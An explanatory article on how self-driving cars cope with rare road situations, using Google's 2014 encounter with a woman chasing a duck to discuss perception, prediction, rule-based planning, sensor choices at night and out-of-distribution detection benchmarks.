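# How self-driving cars handle rare road situations that no traffic rule anticipates

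## What happened when a self-driving car met a woman chasing a duck?

A self-driving car uses hardware and software to drive without a human at the wheel. Google started work on such cars in 2009, and the project later became the company Waymo. The engineers first tested the cars mainly on freeways, then turned to city streets. A mile of city driving is much more complex than a mile on the freeway, according to Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car*.

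Street driving also produced events that nobody on the team had imagined. The best known happened in Mountain View, California, Google's home town, some time before late November 2014. One of Google's test cars drove up to a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the road with a broom. Google's managers told the story at conferences for the next two years, and journalists retold it. Their versions differ most on how it ended.

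### The accounts

An early and the least flattering account came from a San Jose Mercury News reporter whom Google had invited for a half-hour ride. In *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, Johnson (2014) described an elderly woman flailing a broom at the duck and a car that "stopped and refused to go farther". He used the scene to introduce a weakness that Google's researchers conceded to him. Odd situations could still make the cars shut down and strand their passengers, and a researcher then had to take the wheel and step on the gas. Johnson did not report that anyone did so in the duck incident.

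Chris Urmson, who ran the project, gave a more positive account in his 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, saying that the vehicle had managed to slow down and drive safely. He told the story again that July at a symposium near Detroit, according to a Detroit Free Press report that Government Technology carried as *Google Tests Autonomous Cars for ‘Weird Situations’ on Surface Streets*. Urmson pointed out that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles handbook doesn't cover such a scene, and argued that the car must be able to recognize that something is weird and let it play out. The reporter added that a human driver might watch the woman and the duck and go through when a gap opened, whereas Google's car would wait until its sensors detected nothing in the way.

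A month later, *Top 5 questions about self driving cars in Austin* (2015), a Google post now on Waymo's site, used the duck as an example of how the company prepared its car for unusual situations. According to the post, Google gave the car general capabilities for detecting unfamiliar objects and other road users, then a lot of practice in varied situations, rather than teaching it to handle very specific things. The post added that the best response to a confusing situation, for software or a person, is most often to slow down or stop until more information is available.

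John Krafcik, who had become the project's chief executive, told the story in Detroit in January 2016. According to WardsAuto, the woman was doing rough figure eights, and Google had no code that specifically addressed this, yet "the car knew what to do". It waited until the way was clear, then drove on. No line of code mentioned ducks or brooms, but if Google's description of its method is right, the car had plenty of code that made it slow down for things in its path whose movements it could not predict.

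All these people describe a woman in an electric wheelchair, a bird, a public road, and a car that slowed or stopped. None of them mentions an injury or a collision. The accounts differ in small details. Splinter's *Google's self-driving cars are smart, but can they beat Murphy's Law?*, whose reporter watched Google's video of the event, calls the bird a wild turkey. Automotive Testing Technology International, retelling Krafcik's talk in January 2016, placed the event in the previous year. That cannot be right, because the Star Tribune (2014) had printed Johnson's story on 24 November 2014.

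The larger gap is in how the encounter ended. Nobody recorded how long the car stood there or stated plainly whether a person took over. A test driver with a working steering wheel and pedals was almost certainly in the front seat, because California required someone on board who could take control, and Johnson reported that the Mountain View tests were using modified Lexus hybrids. Fortune (2016) reported that test drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times in a period that included most of 2015. Google's simulations indicated that in 13 of those cases the car would otherwise have made contact with another object. The count might not include a driver who only got a safely stopped car moving again.

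Krafcik's version is the only one in which the car sets off again, and it deserves some caution. He told it more than a year after the event, and the phrase "on its own" comes from the reporter's paraphrase. The same article gives Google's test mileage as about 13 million, but Urmson told a Senate committee two months later that it was just over 1.4 million (*Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google*, 2016). Splinter's reporter, who saw the video, described the car slowing down but did not mention it leaving. Every version also comes from Google. Steve Shladover, a research engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, warned Splinter's reporter that the company never shared details and released only "high level summary information, carefully packaged".

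Johnson's and Krafcik's accounts can both be true. The car probably stopped for an unknown time and then drove on, with or without help. There is good evidence that it avoided the woman, but the only evidence that it resolved the situation unaided is one second-hand sentence.

### Perception, prediction and planning

In a safety report for the public, Waymo (2020) divided driving into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? The car locates itself by matching live sensor data against a detailed three-dimensional map that staff made beforehand. The other three questions correspond to the main parts of the software.

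Perception turns sensor data into objects with positions, speeds and labels. Much of the distance information comes from lidar, which times reflected laser pulses and so works in the dark. Cameras add colour, and radar measures speed, even in rain or fog. In the Mountain View scene, perception had to produce something like one box for the woman and her wheelchair and a much smaller box for the duck, and update both as they moved. Labelling them was harder because, as Google's staff wrote in *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015), they sorted moving objects into vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A person steering an electric wheelchair is only roughly a pedestrian, and a duck fits none of these groups, although Google also claimed that its sensors could tell a deer from an inanimate object such as a mailbox.

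The prediction software estimates where each road user may move in the next few seconds, based on its current speed and direction and the developers' data on that type of road user. Waymo's safety report gives the example that pedestrians are slower than cyclists but can change direction more suddenly. The software produces a set of possible paths for each object and keeps revising them. Google's cars made a new forecast ten times a second, according to CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus*. Figure eights are close to a worst case for this method because the wheelchair's current direction is a poor guide to where it will be two seconds later, and data on ordinary pedestrian crossings doesn't include the pattern.

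Planning chooses the car's own path and speed. Urmson explained in his TED talk that the result comes down to two numbers, one for the steering wheel and one for the brake or gas. He used a pedestrian who might step off the kerb to show how planning deals with uncertainty. A driver-assistance system has to ignore such a person, because drivers will not accept a car that brakes unexpectedly. A self-driving car can slow down, take a better look and then react. The duck scene calls for the same response to two objects with unpredictable paths, and a planner can brake for both without recognising that one is chasing the other.

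Krafcik's talk of lines of code is now somewhat dated. Waymo (2021) said that perception, prediction and planning all used machine-learned models. The behaviour of such models comes largely from examples, so it is important to know what those examples covered.

### Four terms for the limits of preparation

Developers first restrict where and when a car may drive. The operational design domain is the set of roads, hours, speeds and weather in which a driving system is meant to work. It can be as small as one fixed route in daylight or as large as several cities. In November 2025 California's DMV approved an amended domain for Waymo, and the company told the state's utilities commission that the change lets it expand into more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. A sudden snowstorm can put a car outside its domain, and Waymo designs its cars to detect this and come to a safe stop.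 But the domain describes only the setting, so it offers no protection against what people and animals do there. When Google's car met the woman chasing a duck in Mountain View, it was presumably inside its domain, on a street that Google had mapped and meant its cars to drive.

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on, so the model's past accuracy is no guide to its accuracy on that input. A prediction model might be right about 99 ordinary pedestrians in 100 and still be useless for a wheelchair circling a duck. An input can be out-of-distribution for one model but not another. The car's perception model may have been trained on thousands of wheelchairs and locate this one perfectly, while its prediction model was trained on none that moved this way. In a talk that the US Department of Transportation's research centre summarised in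 *Realizing Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016), Urmson argued that the software must be able to flag an anomaly, his plainer word for such a case, and give it a little more space.

The long tail is the very large number of event types that are each rare but together occur regularly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and each occurs once in 10 million miles. Most drivers will never see any particular one, but together they occur once every 1,000 miles. A fleet covering 10,000 miles a week, roughly what Google's did in early 2016 according to the Volpe Center, would meet ten of them a week. At a conference that March, Urmson listed a streaker, a pedestrian who rolled over the hood, and three cars driving the wrong way in Austin (Business Insider, *Google's self-driving car hit a bus*). Google's engineers had tried to anticipate such events, even simulating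 people who crawl across the road on their stomachs, but Fortune (2016) noted that the team had not considered most of what its cars actually met.

An edge case is the industry's term for an unusual situation that the developers did not design or train the system for. People often dispute whether a given event qualifies, and the dispute matters because the term can be used as an excuse. The bus crash in Business Insider's headline is an example. On 14 February 2016, a Google car that had pulled to the right side of its lane to make a turn was blocked by sandbags, moved back towards the middle at 2 miles per hour, and hit a passing bus. The combination of sandbags, a wide lane and a bus could be called an edge case, though one could reply that buses and obstructions are ordinary traffic. Google later changed the software to reflect that large vehicles are less likely to yield, which looks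 more like correcting an ordinary misjudgement than preparing for a freak event.

### Three ways a scene can be new

Unusual situations cause several kinds of problems, which affect different parts of the driving system. Sometimes the object is unfamiliar, as in Urmson's example of a bicycle built for half a dozen riders. The perception system may have no good label for it, or may split it into several cyclists riding impossibly close together. Google's test-track staff bought giant stuffed birds from a Halloween shop to create the same difficulty.

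Sometimes a familiar kind of road user behaves oddly. In *Scenes from the street, March 2016* (2016), Google's staff described half a dozen people leapfrogging through traffic in front of one of the cars, imitating the arcade game Frogger. Even if a system correctly labels each of them as a pedestrian, it must predict their movements with models built from people who walk. Mays (2016), in *Google's Autonomous Car Chief*, reported that the car "basically stayed put" until the stunt was over.

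A situation can also be new when everything in view is familiar and behaves normally, but the combination is unusual. Google's testers placed a portable toilet at the edge of a road and had someone step out of it beside the car. Portable toilets are common at roadworks, but a prediction model's training data may include no example of a pedestrian stepping out of one.

The duck chase is mainly a case of odd behaviour and an odd combination. Wheelchairs, brooms and ducks are all everyday things, but people in wheelchairs seldom drive in loops in the middle of the road. An observer can make sense of the woman's loops only by connecting them with the duck, and can then guess that she will turn when it does. Splinter's reporter described software that plotted a future for every object on the road, but it is unclear from the accounts whether it could link one object's future to another's. The duck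 may also have been an unfamiliar object, if the software had no category for it.

The car had to avoid hitting anyone and then get going again. By every account it hit nobody, and stopping was almost enough to ensure that. How well it handled getting going again is harder to judge from outside, and too much caution can keep a car from moving at all. Google's engineers had already run into this conflict in normal traffic. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team that wrote software fixes, told Johnson that if a car is always yielding, "everybody will just stomp on you all day". In 2014 the person in the front seat could resolve the problem by pressing the pedal. Without that person, something else has to establish that the chase is over and the road is clear.

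## Why can a list of traffic rules not cover such events?

Urmson told the 2015 symposium in Michigan that "there are no rules" for the duck scene, according to Government Technology. He was right in a narrow sense, but traffic law also includes duties broad enough to apply to any unexpected event. A driver who hit the woman could not have defended himself by saying that the handbook doesn't mention such a situation. These duties are difficult for a driving system because they apply to the scene but don't specify what the car should do.

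### Specific rules and general duties

A specific rule pairs a situation with an action. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* contains many such rules. For example, drivers who cannot change lanes to pass a cyclist must leave at least three feet of space, and drivers passing a streetcar stopped at a safety zone may go no faster than 10 miles per hour. Rules like these suit a computer, which can measure distance and speed better than a person can.

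A general duty sets a standard of conduct without specifying the situations it covers. One example is California's basic speed law, last amended in 1963. Justia's *CA Veh Code § 22350* (2024) reproduces the law, which prohibits driving "at a speed greater than is reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road, or at any speed that "endangers the safety of persons or property". The law applied to Google's car in front of the duck as much as to any other car, but it sets no numerical speed limit.

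The handbook section, California DMV's *Laws and Rules of the Road (Continued)* (2020), comes closer to covering this scene. It tells drivers who see animals near the road to "slow down or stop and proceed when it is safe" and to follow directions from the person in charge of the animals. Drivers still have to decide whether a woman waving a broom at a duck is in charge of it. The department last modified this section in June 2025, according to its record, so Urmson's edition may have been different.

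Britain is also basing its approval of self-driving vehicles on a general duty. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. In June 2026 the government published a draft for comment in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Two of the draft's ten principles clearly apply to the duck: vehicles should stay under control "during unexpected events" and respond to hazards with "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action". Neither principle specifies how long a vehicle should wait.

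In 2025 the government asked the public and the industry what careful and competent driving means, and it reported that no clear definition emerged. People who attended its six workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering judging automated lane-keeping systems against a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That makes it clearer who the model driver is, but not what that driver would do about the duck. The British draft also sets no numerical target, partly because trials in Britain are too small to show whether a vehicle has met one.

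Human drivers can carry out vague duties because they judge the situation as it happens, and a court can review their judgement afterwards. But developers have to build the judgement into the software before they know what the situation will be.

### From clauses to code

The simplest way to turn a rule into software is if-then logic, such as "if the light is red, stop before the line". The right next action also depends on what the car is already doing, so engineers often organise the conditions into a state machine, which is a list of modes and the conditions for switching between them. The modes might include following a lane, waiting at a stop line and overtaking. For example, a car following its lane switches to a "stopped for obstacle" mode when something blocks its path, and switches back when the path is clear.

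A state machine that simple would handle the duck badly. The woman's figure eights would take her out of the lane and back into it every few seconds, and the car would start and brake each time. An engineer could require the path to stay clear for five seconds before the car moves, but then the car would also wait needlessly after every ordinary pedestrian had crossed. The engineer would then add an exception for pedestrians who keep walking, and another for those who stop on the kerb and turn round. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe rule-based planners as brittle and hard to scale, partly because the rules and exceptions keep growing. They favour systems built around language models, so they have a reason to stress this weakness, but the duck example shows how it can arise.

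According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), several other research teams have translated Germany's road traffic regulation into formal logic. Some used temporal logic, which can express that a condition must always hold, or must hold until something else happens. A program can then test a planned path against the regulation. But a result that is only pass or fail is of little use when every available path breaks some rule, because the planner must select which rule to break and by how much.

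### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a formal method for this problem. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv, and used the method to specify how its cars should behave.

A realization is one complete way the scene could play out, including the paths of the car and everyone else. A rule can be defined as a function r that assigns each realization x a number r(x) of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations.

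The choice of scoring function affects how a car breaks a rule when it has to. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit gets the same score however long it speeds. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes as hard as it can.

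A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with an order of priority. The order can be partial, so engineers may leave two rules unranked against each other. Realization x is at least as good as realization y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. If engineers rank all the rules in a single line, the planner compares realizations on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if there is a tie. The planner does not exclude any outcome as infeasible, so when every option is bad, the car still picks the least bad one.

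The main example from Censi and colleagues is a car with an obstacle in its lane. The top rule is not to remain blocked. Below it are two rules, staying in the lane and keeping a minimum distance from the obstacle, and neither ranks above the other. A preference for shorter paths comes last. Any path that gets past the obstacle ranks above stopping behind it. Passing within the lane violates the distance rule and swinging out violates the lane rule, so the rulebook doesn't rank either path above the other until someone adds a priority. They tried both orders in planning experiments for a Renault Zoe. The planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, and it crossed the lane boundary when distance ranked higher.

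nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited operating domain. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals". They put human safety at the top and considered all the other priorities open for discussion. In their view the priorities that concern safety and liability should come from regulation after a public debate, and engineers should not be the ones to choose them.

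### People, animals and property

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the federal transport minister appointed, published twenty ethical rules. The seventh gives top priority to protecting human life when harm is unavoidable, and requires developers to program cars to accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. In its commentary, the commission added that if no person would be injured, protecting "highly developed animals" should come before avoiding simple property damage.

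Together, these statements rank people first, then highly developed animals, then property. That ranking would be easy to write into a rulebook, but the commission didn't define "highly developed", so a programmer would have to decide whether a duck qualifies.

The commission had doubts about its ranking. Choosing to damage property could be a mistake if the property is a road tanker that then spills its oil, or if the damage brings down a city's power grid. The members accepted that no general rule can deal with every situation. They adopted the ranking anyway because it was technically feasible and they expected it to reduce accidents the most in most cases. They declined to offer a formula for choosing between one human life and another, since such decisions depend on the specific situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved.

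The ranking is less useful in the duck case than it first appears, because the commission wrote it for harm that the car cannot avoid. In Mountain View the car could avoid all harm by standing still, but this would delay it. The ranking places the woman above the duck, but it doesn't specify how small a risk to either of them would justify moving.

### The duck scene with four ranked rules

Suppose a car has four rules, in this order: do not hit a person, do not hit an animal, stay in lane, make progress. It can wait, cross the centre line to creep past, or drive straight on. The chances and delays below are invented to illustrate the problem.

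| Rule, highest priority first | Wait | Creep past | Drive on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not hit a person | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Do not hit an animal | 0 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |
| Stay in lane | kept | broken | kept |
| Make progress | 30 seconds' delay | 10 seconds' delay | no delay |

The table differs in one way from the formalism of Censi and colleagues, who score complete outcomes, including the woman's path. A real car doesn't know her path, so each column covers many possible outcomes and the first two rows give chances. The zeros for waiting are correct only if we count just the collisions the car causes, since she could always steer into a stationary car. Censi and colleagues make a similar distinction and rank collisions that are the car's fault higher.

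If any chance of a collision counts as a violation, waiting is the best option under the first rule, and the other three never affect the planner's choice. The car will keep waiting for as long as there is any chance that the woman will turn towards it. The same rule would make a taxi service unworkable, because it would stop the car from moving on any street with pedestrians, where the chance that one of them stumbles into the road is never exactly zero.

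The obvious fix is to ignore chances below some threshold. The next table shows which path ranks highest at three thresholds, with the rules in their original order and then with the last two swapped.

| Chance of collision the car ignores | Staying in lane ranks above progress | Progress ranks above staying in lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1 in 10,000 | Wait | Wait |
| Up to 1 in 100 | Wait | Creep past |
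| Up to 1 in 5 | Drive on | Drive on |

With the original order, the car never creeps past, whatever the threshold, because waiting keeps it in its lane and staying in lane outranks progress. A developer who wants the car to go around obstacles has to swap the two rules or write an exception for crossing the line. No reasonable developer would then let the car ignore a 1-in-5 chance of hitting someone, but they could plausibly set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and whether the car waits or moves depends on which they choose.

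None of the four rules gives that number, and neither does "reasonable or prudent" or "careful and competent". Its consequences are also hard to see from a single scene. A fleet that met ten such scenes a week, and crept past each time at a 1-in-1,000 risk, would hit a person about once every 100 weeks. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, perhaps considering that the contact would be at walking pace.

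The rulebooks paper has a similar gap. Its rule about distance from obstacles needs a minimum distance, which the rules themselves don't supply. Censi and colleagues suggest that engineers set it by hand or learn it from driving data. Replacing strict priorities with a weighted sum doesn't remove the problem, because a developer would then have to choose how many seconds of delay to accept to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting a woman in a wheelchair. Many people would find that choice harder to defend in public than a minimum distance.

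### Why a longer list doesn't help

Adding more rules is not enough, because rules depend on the labels that the perception software assigns, and those labels can be wrong. If the software labels a duck as debris, the rule about animals gives every path a score of zero and does not protect the duck.

Even the legal labels can depend on facts that a car cannot observe. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* defines "pedestrian" to include a person in a self-propelled wheelchair who, because of a physical disability, could not otherwise get about as a pedestrian. A camera can detect the wheelchair but not the disability. Any sensible developer would treat the woman as a pedestrian anyway, but would be relying on common sense rather than the legal definition.

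Rules also conflict, and a longer list has more conflicts. California's handbook tells drivers to slow down or stop for animals, and elsewhere tells them not to block normal traffic by driving too slowly. It sometimes sets the priority, as when it tells drivers to obey a police officer's directions even against signs, signals or laws. Rulebooks are good at recording such priorities once somebody has decided them, but 200 rules make 19,900 pairs that could conflict. Sorting the rules into a dozen ranked groups greatly reduces the work, though the rules within each group still have to be weighed against one another. A priority that is sensible in nearly every case can also be wrong in a particular one, as the oil tanker example shows.

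Another difficulty is the number of ways that facts about a scene can combine. If a planner's behaviour depends on just 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations. Many are impossible and most of the rest are harmless, but no team can read through them all to find the ones where the rules give a silly answer, as they do in the duck scene.

Finally, rules give little information about what other people intend. Urmson showed the Michigan audience a second scene, in which the light turned green for three lanes of traffic while a cyclist was about to ride through his red light. Two human drivers moved off and forced him to swerve. Google's car waited because its sensors had measured the cyclist's speed and its software had predicted that he would not stop. Every car had a green light, but the right decision depended on predicting that someone else would break a rule.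 Yu and colleagues use the example of a ball rolling into the street, which suggests that a child may be running after it. An engineer can write a rule for balls, but it won't apply to a kite or a runaway puppy. Similarly, a rulebook can rank the possible outcomes of the woman following the duck or giving up, but it gives no way to estimate which is more likely.

### What a few general rules can do

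Defenders of rules reasonably reply that a car doesn't need a rule about ducks if it has a rule against hitting anything. It can treat every solid object as something to avoid, drive slowly enough to stop within the space it knows to be free, and hold back while something near its path moves unpredictably. These few rules don't require the car to tell a duck from a turkey or know why the woman has a broom. Formal models such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which defines safe distances mathematically, rest on a similar idea. Google described its approach in much the same way, and its car hit nobody in the encounter with the woman.

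This reply seems correct about collisions, and avoiding them is the most important part of the task. It also explains why a company could operate with about 15 rules when the full traffic code might need 200. But somebody still has to decide when it is safe to proceed, which the handbook leaves to the driver. That includes deciding how much space counts as free when the woman might turn at any moment, how slow is slow enough, and what would show that the chase is over. Without good answers, a car can satisfy all its safety rules and still wait indefinitely.

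The general rules also rely on perception more than they seem to. The car has to detect the object ahead, even if it doesn't have to recognize it as a duck, and a small bird low on the road is easier to miss than a woman in a wheelchair.

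## How does a car notice something it was not trained to recognise?

Whether a car detects an object at all depends first on its sensors, and sensors differ most at night.

### What each sensor measures in the dark

*Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) describes the camera as a passive sensor. A camera records whatever light bounces off an object, and the software has to separate the object from its background by differences in brightness or colour. Light arrives as individual photons, and the number that reaches a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of its average. Suppose, with invented figures, that in daylight each pixel collects 100,000 photons from the road and 105,000 from a slightly paler kitten. The difference of 5,000 is far larger than the random variation of about 300. If the same pixels collect 100 and 105 photons at night, the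 difference of 5 is smaller than the random variation of about 10.

Software can make the difference easier to detect by adding neighbouring pixels together. If the kitten covers 100 pixels, the totals are 10,000 and 10,500, and the random variation is about 100. But at twice the distance the kitten covers 25 pixels, and the difference falls from five times the random variation to two and a half times, so the car may detect the animal only when it is close. Adding pixels also doesn't remove the real differences in brightness caused by patches and tar seams in the road, which can hide an animal or look like one.

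Lidar measures shape and doesn't need contrast, so a kitten appears as a small bump on the road whatever its colour. Lidar's main weakness here is the spacing between pulses. If they are 0.2 degrees apart, they land about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, and a kitten might return one pulse or none. At 20 metres it would return several. Radar uses radio waves and can also work in glare and dust, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*, but its picture is coarse, and a small animal reflects little of the signal.

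### The dispute over Tesla's night-time hours

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. The company removed radar from its cars in 2021 and has never sold one with lidar, as Digital Trends noted. On 3 October 2026 it extended the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, from 10 pm to 11 pm. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on X that the main problem limiting the hours was pets that are hard to see at night, and that Tesla was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert pointed out that the service had accepted rides until midnight when it launched in June 2025.

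Kittens may not fully explain Tesla's limits on night driving. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*, noted that the sun sets in Austin just after 7 pm at that time of year, so 11 pm is no darker than 10 pm. Tesla could be adding night driving in small steps, which would be sensible, but Musk didn't specify a test in his post that the cars must pass before the next step.

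Musk called lidar a "fool's errand" in 2019. In 2022, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*, he argued that general-purpose self-driving should rest on cameras and neural networks. In 2025 he added that lidar and radar can make a car less safe when their readings conflict with those of the cameras, a problem he called "sensor contention". This argument has some force, because if the radar registers an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software must choose which to rely on, and a wrong choice means either a collision or a needless stop.

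Musk's most recent argument, quoted by Potter in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, is that cameras can see very well in the dark "when the AI is doing the photon count". He seems to mean that the neural network works from raw light readings rather than a picture processed for human eyes. That could help, because processing can discard faint differences. But random variation also affects the raw readings, which limits what any software can recover from them.

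Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, had already argued the opposite in a talk to start-up founders. According to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, he accepted that people drive with just their eyes and called cameras a very reasonable choice for roughly matching human drivers or building a driver-assistance product. For anything safer, he said, "weak sensing" makes progress level off too early. Pplware's *Waymo revela o erro que está a impedir a Tesla* reported his examples, which included a pedestrian at the roadside in a Phoenix dust storm and children running after a dog on an unlit street. In both, lidar produced a clear image while the camera image was almost useless. Cost used to be a strong argument against lidar, but the carmaker Rivian now puts the price at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle, according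 to Potter.

Dolgov has as much at stake in lidar as Musk has in cameras, but the physics favours Dolgov on the narrow question of detecting a grey animal on a grey road in the dark. Tangermann's claim that lidar and radar would certainly detect kittens of any shade is slightly overstated, because a distant kitten may return too few pulses.

It is harder to establish which company's cars hit fewer animals. Price's *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash* (2026) reported that by 12 October Musk was calling Waymo's cars "pet destroyers". Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail story, adds that Musk claimed Tesla had solved the kitten problem and would release an update, but gave no data or release date. The same story cites federal records in which Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals between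 July 2025 and July 2026, while Tesla reported one, involving a car with a human supervisor.

These counts are almost useless for comparing the two systems. Tesla's robotaxis covered only about 380,000 driverless miles in the service's first year, according to figures TechRadar took from Electrek. If Waymo drove 50 million miles in the period of its nine crashes, probably an underestimate, Tesla would have had about 0.07 crashes at the same rate. Lidar also doesn't prevent every such death. A Waymo with all three kinds of sensor ran over the San Francisco cat KitKat in 2025.

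### Why a classifier has to pick a label

Suppose the sensors do register the duck. Perception software then typically passes the data to a classifier, a neural network that gives a score to each label on a fixed list. The scores can be any numbers. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Here sᵢ is the score for label i, n is the number of labels, and exp(s) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power s. The probabilities always add up to 1, whatever is in front of the car. If the only labels are vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the software divides all the probability for the duck among those three labels, all of them wrong.

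Many systems add a "background" label for regions that contain nothing of interest. The system can then label an unfamiliar object, such as a duck, as background instead of assigning it to a known object class. This can be the worst outcome, because the planner may receive no object at all.

### Two novelty scores

A developer can try to detect unfamiliar objects from the classifier's output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed a simple baseline, the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest of the probabilities in the formula above. If this probability falls below a threshold, the software flags the object as possibly unfamiliar.

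If an object's three possible labels have scores of 9, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 8,103, 2.7 and 1. They add up to about 8,107, so the top probability is 8,103 / 8,107, or about 0.9995. If a second object's scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, the exponentials are about 7.39, 4.48 and 4.06. They add up to about 15.93, so the top probability is only 7.39 / 15.93, or about 0.46. A threshold of 0.7 would pass the first object and flag the second.

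Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed using an energy score instead:

E = −ln[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

A lower energy means a more familiar input. The two examples have energies of −ln(8,107), or about −9.0, and −ln(15.93), or about −2.8. The last row of the table adds a case where the two tests disagree.

| Scores for the three labels | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
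| 9, 1, 0 | 0.9995 | −9.0 |
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 | 0.46 | −2.8 |
| 2, −6, −7 | 0.9995 | −2.0 |

Each score in the last row is 7 lower than in the first row. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the top probability doesn't change. The energy score also depends on how large the scores are, so a threshold of −5 on the energy score would flag an object that matches no label well but matches one much better than the others.

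Neither test can catch a confident mistake. If a network gives an overturned shopping trolley a 9 for "vehicle", a 1 for "cyclist" and a 0 for "pedestrian", both tests give it the same result as a real car with those scores, because the scores are all they use. No threshold can separate the two. Such mistakes are plausible because training rewards a network for telling its labels apart. Metal and wheels may be enough to distinguish vehicles from pedestrians, so training may never have required the network to learn what else a vehicle must have. Hein and colleagues (2019) proved that a common type of neural network can be almost completely confident about inputs very far from its training data.

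### Finding objects without naming them

To avoid a collision, a car often only needs to detect that something solid is in the way. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and stores the probability that each one is full. Suppose a cell starts at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, and a lidar return from it is 7/3 times as likely if the cell is full as if it is empty. Each return multiplies the odds by 7/3, so after three returns the odds are about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93. A pulse that passes through the cell lowers the odds. None of these steps requires identifying the object, so the method also works for objects the car was not trained to recognise.

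An occupancy network does a similar job with a neural network that estimates from sensor data which parts of the surrounding space are full. Tesla presented one in 2022 that works from camera images. It can detect an object without naming it, but the images must contain enough contrast to make the object detectable. Occupancy networks are trained on examples, so an unusual shape can be out-of-distribution for them too.

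Developers can also have the software group nearby lidar points that move together and track them as a generic "unknown object" with a position, size and speed. This is more useful to the planner than a set of full cells, because the object's past movement gives some idea of where it is going. But a generic label leaves out much of the information that a specific one would provide. A plastic bag and a rock can fill the same space, but the car should brake hard only for the rock. It is also harder to predict how an object will move without knowing whether it is a toddler or a traffic cone.

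Open-vocabulary detection tries to name objects without a fixed list of categories. It uses models trained on captioned pictures, such as OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. The model converts an image region and a phrase into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. An engineer can then search for "duck" or "person with a broom" without collecting thousands of labelled examples. A person or another system still has to supply the phrases, and the model can match a strange object to the wrong one. Training on captioned web images is also probably poor preparation for recognising an object that appears as a dozen dim pixels on a dark road.

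### What the road-anomaly benchmarks contain

SegmentMeIfYouCan, which Chan and colleagues published in 2021, tests whether software can find the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects. One part has 100 test images from the web, each with at least one such object somewhere in view, often an animal or a strange vehicle. The other has 327 test images with obstacles on the road ahead.

A common measure is the share of ordinary pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On the web images, the maximum softmax probability method wrongly flagged 72% of ordinary pixels. Another measure, average precision, summarises across all thresholds what share of the flagged pixels are unfamiliar. The softmax method scored 28% on that measure, whereas RbA, a method from Nayal and colleagues (2023), exceeded 90% on both parts of the benchmark. Training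 for many of the strongest methods includes street scenes with unrelated objects pasted in.

Fishyscapes (Blum et al., 2019) includes street photographs with pasted-in objects and real photographs of small obstacles, such as boxes, that researchers had placed on roads. The maximum softmax probability had an average precision below 2% on the real photographs. The obstacles are so small that even a low false-alarm rate among the ordinary pixels produces more false alarms than correct detections.

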